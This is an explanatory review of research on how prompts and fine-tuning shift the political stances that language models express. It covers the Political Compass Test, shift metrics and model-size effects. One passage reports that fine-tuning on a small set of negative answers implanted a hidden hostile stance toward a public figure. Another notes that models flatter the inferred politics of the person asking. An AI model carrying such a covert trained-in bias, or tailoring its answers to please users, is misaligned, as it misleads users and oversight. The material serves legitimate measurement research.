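# Which properties of language models make them susceptible to stance manipulation

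## What is susceptibility to a stance, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It produces answers, summaries and arguments by adding one of these at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers, usually billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers, and they then stay fixed while people use the model.

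A stance is a position for or against something (a policy, a person, an ideology) that a model expresses in its answers. The term does not imply that the model believes what it says. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats one-sided answers on subjects such as vaccination and immigration as stable patterns in how models present charged material, and does not infer belief or intent from them. Susceptibility is how far a given prompt or amount of training moves the expressed stance in the intended direction, and it differs between models.

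The difference matters in practice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers already use invented characters to simulate survey respondents, and that some commercial systems adapt their answers to traits a user has supplied. Governments and political organisations have also begun to host their own models, which they can retrain as they like.

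### Two routes to a stance

Developers build these models in stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text, only to predict what comes next. The base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to answer requests. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses. Safety training comes later and shapes what the model declines to write and how it handles contested subjects. It often uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

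A model family is a set of models from one developer and generation that share data and methods but differ in size. Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, has models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. A developer can also make a model by distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and retrain these open-weight models.

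The easiest way to change a model's stance is through the prompt. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) told eight models to suppose that they were, for example, a woman or a person from Canada taking part in a test, then asked whether they agreed or disagreed with political propositions. A persona is a described character or identity like these that someone asks or trains a model to speak as. Prompting changes the model's input but not its parameters, so the effect ends when the instruction is removed.

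Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, acts on the model's weights, so the stance it produces appears without any prompt asking for it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Min and colleagues used it on four open-weight models, with 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about one public figure and 100 pairs on unrelated subjects. Afterwards, the models answered ordinary questions about that person negatively, although nothing in the questions called for it. A stance produced by fine-tuning is a trained-in stance, while one produced by text in the prompt is a prompted stance. Either counts as movement only if it differs from the model's default stance, the position it expresses without such influence.

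### The Political Compass Test

To show that a stance has moved, researchers must measure it, usually with the Political Compass Test, a quiz that has been online since 2001. The test has 62 propositions on six topics, including the economy, religion and sex (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Each is a single sentence, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, each between −10 and +10, on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

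The site does not publish its weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. On 50 held-out sets, the fitted model's typical error was below 0.004 points. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic proposition, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for a social one. A respondent who answered at random would therefore get economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points around the centre, and social scores with a standard deviation of about 1.2. These figures help in interpreting studies that report a one-point shift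 in a language model's score, because that shift is smaller than either standard deviation.

### Four things that a shift can reflect

Suppose a model scores −4 on the economic axis by default and +3 when prompted to answer as a free-market conservative. The seven-point difference is harder to interpret than to compute.

How far a model's score moves under a persona depends first on how well the model can portray that persona's view. If the view is about markets, for example, the model must also answer propositions with no obvious link to markets as such a person would. A model that can't do this looks resistant because its score barely changes. In the experiments of Debevc and colleagues, the share of the smallest Gemma 3 model's answers that pointed towards the persona's side of each axis was about 0.50 under every persona, the level expected by chance, and its coordinates stayed near the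 centre. Its score was steady because it couldn't portray the personas, not because it held firm or had moderate politics.

A model may also have the ability and still decline to use it, because training has taught it to avoid taking sides. Willingness in this sense is a property of behaviour and needs its own measurement. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built one. They wrote 105 political prompts, collected free-text answers, and had another language model sort each answer into four grades of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer". Their analysis then runs in two stages, both taken from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardised exams. The opening stage models only whether an answer is an avoidance. In its usual form the equation is

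$$P(\text{no answer on item } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}{1 + e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

where θ is the model's score on the underlying trait, β_i marks how high that score must be before avoidance becomes more likely than not on item i, and α_i is how sharply the item separates one model from another. Political position enters only afterwards, for the answers that took a position. On this accounting the off-the-shelf models often avoided the question more than they leaned. The models were GPT-3.5 and a Llama with 1 billion parameters, both with versions fine-tuned to the left and right for calibration, so the finding is better evidence that the distinction matters than a guide to current systems. A forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing erases it altogether.

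A manipulation can overwrite a model's default stance or only mask it, as a persona prompt does. To learn whether fine-tuning has overwritten the default, a researcher has to ask the questions with no persona and no hint of the stance, then compare the answers with those of the original model. Even then, a difference may not come from the political content of the training text, because neutral text can also shift the scores. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and ran 2,693 tests on the results. Neutral text moved the scores about as often as political text did. For Mistral 7B, the change was statistically significant in every task on both axes with either kind of text. For Llama 3 8B, the neutral datasets produced a significant shift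 on the social axis in all four tasks, and the political datasets did so in three. Some of these shifts may be small, since statistical significance doesn't measure size. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model on partisan text needs to compare it with a copy fine-tuned on neutral text before attributing a new score to the partisan content.

A model's default stance is also hard to measure because it can vary with the prompt. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six frontier models' answers shift with the asker's apparent politics, and much more for one partisan identity than for the other. Even a bare questionnaire may unintentionally contain such a cue.

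Finally, a model can move in the opposite direction from the one the prompt calls for. In a study with 200,000 personas, Bernardelle and colleagues found that three of their four smaller models moved to the economic right when the prompt added the label "left-libertarian". Perhaps the word "libertarian", which in American usage often refers to a pro-market position, outweighed the word "left". Whatever the cause, this is a misinterpretation of the label, but a measure that ignores direction would record it as high susceptibility.

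The data do not always let us tell these four apart. Debevc and colleagues prompted for an authoritarian left-winger. Averaged over the seven models larger than 1 billion parameters, 74% of economic answers pointed left as intended, but only 48% of social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Few such people may appear in the models' training text, safety training may make authoritarian answers less likely, or the prompt may not convey what its writers meant. Debevc and colleagues do not identify the cause, and the questionnaire alone is not enough to determine it.

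### The measures

The signed shift is the simplest measure. With μ for the mean score on one axis,

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{manipulated}} - \mu_{\text{default}}$$

and the free-market conservative above gives 3 − (−4) = +7. A model that went left under the same prompt would get a negative number. Order matters here, and papers are careless about it. Löhr and colleagues print a formula that subtracts the persona's score from the baseline, yet the shifts they report count movement to the right as positive, which is the opposite order.

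Their scoring also brings out why a shift needs its starting point beside it. In place of the website's hidden weights they use a method from Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*. For each political direction d they take the answers that agree, A, and those that disagree, D, and compute

$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A}{A+D} - \frac{D}{A+D}, \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

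so that −1 means agreement with every left-wing proposition and with no right-wing one, and +1 the reverse. All eight models started on the left. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, stood at −0.917 on the economic axis, and the persona of a woman moved it by −0.083. Löhr and colleagues count the Llama models as nearly free of gender stereotypes. But −0.917 and −0.083 add up to −1, the end of the scale: the model went as far left as it could go. To the right it had plenty of room and did not use it, with a shift of exactly zero for the persona of a man, so the reading may well be correct. The leftward figure just cannot support it.

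A mean can move by the same amount in a model whose answers hardly vary and in one whose answers are all over the place. Cohen's d takes the spread into account by dividing the shift by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{manipulated}} - \mu_{\text{default}}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{manipulated}}^2 + s_{\text{default}}^2}{2}}$$

The second formula holds for sets of equal size. For example, two hypothetical models could each have three economic scores by default and three under a prompt that asks for a right-wing stance.

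| | Default scores | Scores under the prompt | Signed shift | Pooled SD | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3.5, −3.0, −2.5 | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | +2 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Model B | −7, −3, +1 | −5, −1, +3 | +2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Both models moved two points. In model A, every score under the prompt is to the right of every default score, but in model B the two sets overlap, and the prompted score is further right in only six of the nine possible pairings with a default score.

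Model B may follow the prompt as reliably as model A, despite its lower d. Suppose the three scores belong to a trade unionist, a nurse and a banker, in the same order in both columns. Then each persona in model B moved by exactly two points, as regularly as in model A, and d is low because the unionist and the banker are far apart. Bernardelle and colleagues use the pooled standard deviation, so their values of d depend both on how far the prompt shifts the model's positions and on how much those positions vary between personas. A model that answers alike for every persona can get a large d from a small shift. They also report the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, which is the better measure of regularity.

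What goes into the spread depends on what the researcher varied. If C is the score on one axis and s a particular way of putting the questions (a wording, a language, an order of options), then, as Debevc and colleagues set it out, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)]$ is the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed, because the model spreads its probability over several answers. The term $\text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$ is the variation in the average score from one prompt to the next. Many studies always take the model's most probable answer, which reduces the first term to zero. Debevc and colleagues found that the uncertainty then reappears as greater sensitivity to wording. If such a study also uses only one wording, it will measure very little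 spread, and its d will be misleadingly large.

Coverage answers a different question, namely how much of the political space a model's answers reach when it speaks as many different personas. The researcher lays a grid over the two axes and counts:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{m}{M}$$

where M is the number of cells and m the number that contain at least one persona's position. On a grid of 400 cells, a model that reaches 100 of them has a coverage of 25%. There is no intended direction in this measure, so it captures range and nothing about obedience to a prompt. One stray persona is enough to fill a cell. Coverage therefore grows with the number of personas and with plain noise, and comparisons make sense only between models that faced the same personas on the same grid.

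An average over 62 items can also hide how individual answers changed. Debevc and colleagues also report directional agreement, the proportion of answers that point towards a target side, and extremeness, the proportion that use one of the two "strongly" options. When they told the largest Gemma 3 model to be a centrist, its economic extremeness fell from 0.61 to 0.21, but its agreement with the left-wing direction fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. This appears on the compass as a move to the centre, although most answers stayed on the same side and only dropped the "strongly".

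Outside questionnaires, and for trained-in stances above all, the useful comparison is often between prompts that mention something and prompts that do not. Min and colleagues define

$$\Delta = P(\text{stance} \mid \text{concept mentioned}) - P(\text{stance} \mid \text{concept not mentioned})$$

where the concept may be a person, a company or an ideology, and the probabilities run over many paraphrases of the prompts. If 80% of a model's answers are hostile when a certain politician comes up and 30% are hostile otherwise, Δ is 0.5. The measure picks up a stance that stays invisible until its subject appears. It does not show where the stance came from, because an untouched model may also be harsher about that politician than about gardening. Min and colleagues call it descriptive and make no causal claim from it. To credit the fine-tuning, one would compute Δ before and after training and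 take the difference.

Sorting answers into more than two categories also helps, because a single number for the shift would not show whether a model had switched sides or become neutral. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) reports separate probabilities for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning answers. After training on right-leaning answers about guns, Llama 2 7B gave right-leaning answers on that topic with probability 0.883, neutral ones with 0.094 and left-leaning ones with 0.023.

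### Is the Political Compass Test valid for models?

The best-known criticism of the test comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found 12 earlier papers that had given it to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. Röttger's team gave the propositions and options to ten models, including a late-2023 version of GPT-4, without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models and one other model, Zephyr, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8% of the propositions. Of 100 invalid answers checked by hand, 95% stressed that the model could not have an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and 6% were outright refusals.

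Prompts that forced a choice affected models differently. "You have to pick one of the four options" was enough for some models, including GPT-3.5, which then gave valid answers to at least 80% of the propositions. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose his job. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any of the four forcing prompts. If a model gives valid answers only when forced to choose, its score is weak evidence of how it responds otherwise.

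Wording was a bigger problem. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed in little more than a verb or a noun. Mistral 7B scored (−3.6, −5.2), with the economic score first, when asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5's scores ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both gaps are larger than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the test's website. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another.

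The answers changed again when the models were given no options and were asked instead for a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear side. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests that the four-option format itself makes these models more likely to agree.

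The test's format alone can produce a political score. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always picked the first option in the standard order, regardless of content, would score about (0, +4.36), well into authoritarian territory. Agreeing also moves the score one way on 12 of the 43 social propositions and the other way on 31, so a model that tends to agree will appear to hold a political position.

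The models have also very likely seen the Political Compass quiz, which has been on the web for a quarter of a century. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out exposure to the items or to typical patterns of answers. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi (2026) reversed the sense of the questions and treats the odd shifts that followed as a possible sign of such exposure. This is a problem for studies of personas because a model trained on discussions of how conservatives answer the quiz could reproduce those answers without taking comparable positions in an essay.

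These objections apply most strongly to claims that a model is at a particular point on the map. Susceptibility is a difference between two points, so any distortion that is the same before and after the manipulation cancels out. The distortions that remain are those the manipulation changes, for example when a persona makes a model more willing to answer or to agree. Wording effects can also be large. Röttger and colleagues tested reworded prompts on two models, and for both, the two most distant wordings quoted above gave results about three points apart. A prompted shift of two points, measured with one wording before and one after, could therefore come from the choice of verb in the prompt.

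The obvious remedy is to average over many wordings. Debevc and colleagues test every model and persona with 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and other features. They also use four arrangements of the answer options, so that a model that guesses, or chooses by position or letter, averages out to the exact centre. The personas still separate clearly in the larger models, so part of the movement is a response to content. The language of the questions still shifts scores by 0.5 to 0.8 of a point. Averaging also means that models that ignore the propositions score at the centre, as do models that are moderate about them. Directional agreement helps to distinguish the two.

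Other studies let the model answer in free text, as Wachter and colleagues do, which also lets it avoid taking a position. In a variant by Debevc and colleagues, the model writes an answer before it chooses an option, and this systematically changes the coordinates. Free-text answers must then be classified by a person or a model. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked it against human labels on 200 answers. It matched them in 99% of cases for one model and all cases for the other. Open answers are closer to what people ask of these systems, but they are still sensitive to wording. Across ten versions of the open-ended task, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10.

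Another option is to use a different questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues start from a validated political science survey, vary the prompt as part of the measure, and conclude that the choice of instrument could exaggerate models' leftward lean. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the 62 sentences with thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It includes every motion voted on in a given period, so the content doesn't depend on anyone's preference for particular questions.

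Defenders of the Political Compass also cite agreement between tests. Bernardelle and colleagues justify using it partly by David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean in the same direction across many political questionnaires. This is evidence that the lean isn't specific to one website, but it is weaker evidence about how easily a model's scores move. Two questionnaires can both show that a model leans left even if rewording the prompt changes its scores on each. When Kamal and colleagues repeated their work on 8 Values, a rival quiz with four axes, the wording of the prompt significantly affected every score of every model they tested.

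## Do larger models follow a prompted stance more closely?

Larger models usually move further when a prompt gives them a political persona, though the gap between large and small models depends on the persona's politics and on the measure. Bernardelle and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment on this question, giving the Political Compass Test to seven open-weight, instruction-tuned models. Four are small (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B, which was fine-tuned from an earlier Mistral), and three are roughly ten times as large (Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). Only the Llama and Qwen families include both sizes, so only they allow a comparison between large and small models from the same developer.

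The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection of short character descriptions written by language models. Each model answered the 62 propositions as 200,000 of these personas, giving 12.4 million answers per model. Each model then repeated the full set twice, with a different political label at the front of the descriptions each time. For example, "a Brazilian parent who advocates for shows with strong female protagonists" became a "right leaning authoritarian" Brazilian parent in one run and a "left leaning libertarian" Brazilian parent in the other.

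The software blocked every output except the four answer options and took the most probable of those, so no model could refuse or hedge. The experiment therefore shows only which political position models take when they have to take one, not whether larger models are more likely to take one when they could decline.

### Personas without a political label

When the prompt contained only the character, most characters landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the political compass in every model. Each small model's answers covered between 14% and 35% of the compass, and each large model's covered between 37% and 49%. Llama's coverage rose from 35% at 8 billion parameters to 49% at 70 billion, and Qwen's rose from 14% to 37%.

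Nearly all of Llama's gain in coverage was in the authoritarian half, where coverage rose from 12% to 38% in the left quadrant and from 24% to 50% in the right. In the libertarian half, it rose from 57% to 62% in the left quadrant and fell from 43% to 42% in the right.

Llama's 70B model had wider coverage than the 8B model, even though its characters' mean distance from their common centre was slightly smaller (1.45 points, against 1.52). Most of its characters were close together, and a few were far out. In a check on 20,000 of the personas, its scores had an excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, zero for a normal curve) of about 7 on the economic axis and 12 on the social axis. One character is enough to fill a cell, so a few distant characters can widen coverage without raising the mean distance. In Qwen, however, the mean distance grew along with the coverage,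 from 0.76 to 1.28.

The outlying positions seem to be related to the persona descriptions. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the personas into 15 themes and compared each theme's positions with those of all personas together. Business characters were over-represented to the right of the model's average and history characters to the left, while political characters spread towards the far upper-right and lower-left corners. The Llama and Qwen models agreed on these directions at both sizes, but the deviations were sharper in the larger models. Some descriptions are themselves political, such as that of a history student with an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so occupation alone does not explain the deviations. The sharper deviations still suggest that the larger models picked up more of what the descriptions implied. Larger models also produced a wider spread with 20,000 personas from a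 different source, Nemotron-Personas-USA.

### Adding a political label

The table shows the shift each label produced compared with the same characters without the label, with Cohen's d in brackets. Positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authority.

| Model | Coverage, no label | Right-authoritarian, economic | Right-authoritarian, social | Left-libertarian, economic | Left-libertarian, social |
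|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26% | +1.42 (1.01) | +2.66 (1.93) | +0.68 (0.50) | −1.25 (−1.45) |
| Zephyr 7B | 17% | +1.82 (1.68) | +1.83 (2.12) | +1.12 (1.08) | −1.09 (−1.89) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | +1.59 (1.90) | +1.36 (1.77) | +2.83 (3.94) | −0.40 (−0.90) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | +4.52 (2.99) | +3.71 (2.92) | −0.74 (−0.54) | −0.95 (−1.10) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | +4.67 (2.88) | +7.18 (4.32) | −1.02 (−0.98) | −1.90 (−1.70) |
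| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | +5.20 (3.35) | +6.87 (4.15) | −0.90 (−0.88) | −1.89 (−1.74) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37% | +5.55 (4.67) | +6.88 (5.71) | −1.77 (−1.81) | −2.35 (−2.75) |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. On the social axis, the large models shifted by about 7 points and the small ones by 1.4 to 3.7. On the economic axis, only Qwen showed a clear difference between sizes, with a shift of 1.59 points in the small model and 5.55 in the large one. Llama 8B shifted by 4.52 points, and Llama 70B by only 0.15 more.

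The first version of the paper, from 2025, concluded that susceptibility to explicit cues grows with model size. The 2026 revision reports that larger models tended to move further in within-family comparisons, but that the pattern does not hold for every effect size, and it cautions against treating the pattern as a general scaling law. That caution is right, because the comparisons cover only two model families at two sizes each.

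Which model counts as most susceptible depends on whether susceptibility is measured by the raw shift in points or by d, the shift divided by the pooled standard deviation. Under the left-libertarian label, Qwen 7B moved 2.83 points to the economic right, the wrong direction, with a d of 3.94. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.67 points to the right under a label meant to move it that way, but its d was only 2.88. Qwen's d is larger because its characters' scores varied less, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with about 1.6 for Llama.

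Within the Llama family, too, the order depends on the measure. The 70B model followed the right-authoritarian label slightly further than the 8B model on the economic axis when measured by signed shift, but slightly less when measured by d. The order changes again when models are ranked by coverage. Qwen 72B had the largest economic shifts in the intended direction under both labels, but without a label it covered barely more of the compass than Llama 8B.

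Qwen 7B's movement in the wrong direction was also very consistent. For each condition, the researchers computed a Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic, which compares each character's score before and after and is largest when all the changes go the same way. Qwen's value was within 0.2% of the maximum for 200,000 characters, so almost all of them must have moved right. Qwen would therefore appear almost perfectly obedient on a measure of consistency that ignored the intended direction.

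The other two small models that moved right under the left-libertarian label were Mistral and Zephyr. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) had already tested small models from the same four families on the same questionnaire, with 200,000 PersonaHub characters. All four economic shifts had the opposite sign, so the later result is weak evidence that small models tend to misread the label. In the earlier study, Mistral moved 2.18 points left and Zephyr 1.99, as intended. Qwen moved 0.15 left, and Llama, the only small model that moved left in the later study, moved 0.16 right. The earlier label was "left libertarian" and the later one "left leaning libertarian", and other details of the prompts may also have differed.

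In the earlier study, Qwen's unlabelled characters were also an average of 1.56 points from their centre, twice the later figure. The tight clustering behind the d of 3.94 therefore isn't a fixed property of Qwen at this size either. The rightward shifts were much more consistent, with all four small models moving right and towards authority in both studies, by 1.1 to 4.5 points. The economic response of small models to a left-libertarian label is best treated as unstable, and the three wrong-way results as a product of one set-up.

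### Steadiness when the prompt changes

A model that follows personas closely might also react to incidental features of the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this on 20,000 unlabelled personas by reordering the four answer options and rewording the instruction. One version asked for an opinion from the persona's perspective, another asked which position the persona would most likely take, and a third began with "You are" followed by the description.

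They combined the results into a stability score:

$$S = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma_x} + \frac{1}{1+\sigma_y} + \frac{1}{1+\text{JSD}} + \frac{1}{1+\delta}\right)$$

δ is the average distance that the centre of all the characters moved, and σ_x and σ_y measure how much that movement varied on each axis between versions of the prompt. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. A model whose positions never changed would have an overall score of 1.

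Larger models were generally more consistent when the options switched order. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.925 and Qwen 72B scored 0.894, compared with 0.712 for Qwen 7B. The smaller Zephyr was an exception, scoring 0.886 against Llama 3.3 70B's 0.803. Larger models had no advantage when the instruction changed. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.677, below its 8B counterpart's 0.730, and both Qwen models scored 0.800.

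Rewording the prompts moved the centre of Llama 3.1 70B's characters by 0.7 points, while the right-authoritarian label moved it by 8.6 across both axes combined. For Mistral, rewording moved the centre by 1.6 points, slightly more than the left-libertarian label did (1.4). The large models were therefore no steadier under rewording than the small ones, but a strong political label moved them far more than rewording did. In a small model, the two effects can be about equal. However, the researchers reworded only the prompts without labels, so they did not test how much rewording would change the shifts caused by labels.

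### Four sizes in two families

With only two sizes per family, we can't tell where between 8 and 70 billion parameters the difference arises. Debevc and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The table shows directional agreement (the share of answers on the persona's side) for the economic axis and then the social axis. It omits Gemma 3 1B, which stayed at the chance level of 0.50 throughout. The column without a persona shows agreement with the libertarian left, the usual default.

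| Model | No persona | Libertarian left | Libertarian right | Authoritarian left | Authoritarian right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
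| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.44 | 0.57 / 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.75 |

Agreement rises with model size in almost every case, and the personas' clusters of points on the compass move further apart in both families. In Gemma, most of the rise occurs between 4 and 12 billion parameters. From 12 to 27 billion, agreement grows by only a few points per persona, but the answers become more emphatic. Under the libertarian-left persona, the share of economic answers that used a "strongly" option rose from 0.64 to 0.82. This shifts the compass score further, although few answers changed sides.

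Qwen's adherence to the personas rises more gradually with model size, and it dips at 14B for the libertarian right. Gemma 3 12B follows the personas about as closely as the much larger Qwen 3 32B, so size predicts susceptibility much better within a family than between families.

Half of the persona prompts in this experiment were short labels, and the other half described the persona's economic and social principles in several sentences. The longer descriptions pushed the larger models further towards the ends of the economic axis but made no difference in models below 8 billion parameters. This is somewhat surprising, since explaining an ideology should help more when a model has learned little about it.

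Larger models were not consistently better at adopting the authoritarian half of the authoritarian-left persona. Social agreement for that persona rose from 0.48 to 0.53 between Gemma's 4B and 27B models and fell from 0.50 to 0.46 across the Qwen range, while economic agreement rose steeply in both. In a separate English experiment, the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option. A search of these answers found refusals in only 0.04% of cases for this persona's social propositions, so the models were answering in the libertarian direction rather than refusing.

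Some of those answers portray a left-winger well. Gemma 3 27B rejected a proposition about racial superiority, arguing that socialists stand for equality and class solidarity. It also disagreed with "an eye for an eye", saying that offenders should be rehabilitated and that crime has social roots. The test scores both answers as failures to be authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the conflict, so they don't show how common it is. But they show that a model can score low on agreement because it interprets the persona differently from the people who wrote the questionnaire, even though it has understood the persona.

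### Why shifts to the right are larger

In the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, the right-authoritarian label moved the three large models about three to six times as far as the left-libertarian label did. Results were less consistent in their 2024 study of small models. Llama and Qwen moved much further under the right-authoritarian label, Mistral moved about equally far under both, and Zephyr moved further under the left-libertarian one. A trial on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.1 also showed a larger shift under the right-authoritarian label, but it used only 100 characters, too few to provide strong evidence.

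Gemma 3 27B matched a left-wing persona more closely than a right-wing one, although the right-wing persona shifted its economic answers further. Without a persona, 71% of those answers pointed left and 29% pointed right. The libertarian-left persona raised the left-pointing share by 13 percentage points to 84%, while the authoritarian-right persona raised the right-pointing share by 48 points to 77%. The left-wing persona's lead was wider on the social axis, where 94% of answers matched it and 81% matched the right-wing one.

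Gemma 3 12B shows the same pattern in compass coordinates. Its economic score was −2.73 by default, +6.94 as a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 as a Marxist. The shifts were 9.7 and 4.7 points, but both personas ended up almost equally far from the centre. Much of the asymmetry therefore comes from where the models start. A left-leaning libertarian persona is also fairly mild, so a model that is already left-libertarian by default may not need to move much further to match it.

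The two labels also affected the spread of the characters differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, the left-libertarian label cut the characters' mean distance from the group's centre from 1.45 to 0.74, so the coach, the historian and the parent answered much more alike. The right-authoritarian label raised that distance to 2.28. The shift to the right was larger but less uniform, and how far a character moved depended more on the rest of its description.

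### Why larger models move further

If a model's default stance explains much of the difference between left and right prompted stances, it might also explain the difference between small and large models. This requires the default stance to vary with size, and it does. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on the Political Compass Test without personas, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instruction in each. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 3 and two of Aya Expanse, a multilingual family. In all three families, the larger models were further towards the libertarian left. Aya Expanse 8B's scores across languages were scattered around the centre, while nearly all of the 32B model's scores were in a tight left-libertarian cluster.

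The small Llama often gave no usable answer in some languages, which could distort its position, but the Qwen models almost always answered and followed the same trend. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were exceptions to this trend. In Turkish, for example, Aya Expanse 8B was in the authoritarian-right quadrant and the 32B model moved only towards the centre. In the larger models, English answers were among the furthest to the libertarian left, and the 200,000-persona experiment used only English.

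A larger model therefore has more room to move right, and the directional agreement figures give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Under the authoritarian-right persona, the share of economic answers pointing right rose by 6 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B (from 44% to 50%) and by 48 in Gemma 3 27B (from 29% to 77%). Of the 42-point difference between these gains, 15 points come from the larger model's lower starting share and 27 from its higher final share. For Qwen 3 4B and 32B, the difference is 29 points, with 12 from the starting share and 17 from the final share. The extra room accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the difference in gains.

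Having more room to move can't explain why larger models shift further left, because they have less room in that direction. The libertarian-left persona raised agreement on the economic axis by 1 point in Gemma 3 4B and by 13 points in Gemma 3 27B. Llama and Qwen2.5 show the same pattern on both axes under the left-libertarian label.

Better comprehension explains movement in both directions. It also fits the finding that only the larger models used detailed descriptions. It may explain part of the difference in default stance too, because near-random answers, like those of Gemma 3 1B, score near the centre. On that reading, the larger models score further from the centre and respond more to personas because their answers depend more on the proposition's content.

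These tests do not establish that a model comprehends ideologies. As Debevc and colleagues point out, a model could rely on learned regularities in persona labels and the wording of propositions without representing ideologies as a person does. A larger model may also have retained more of the test and of online discussion about it. The advantage of longer descriptions is some evidence against pure recall of labels, but those descriptions state the relevant principles and so contain many of the same regularities.

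Differences in post-training are harder to rule out. Every model in these experiments is instruction-tuned, and developers may tune the small and large members of a family differently. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count may be confounded with such differences. To separate the two, researchers would have to apply identical instruction tuning to base models of several sizes.

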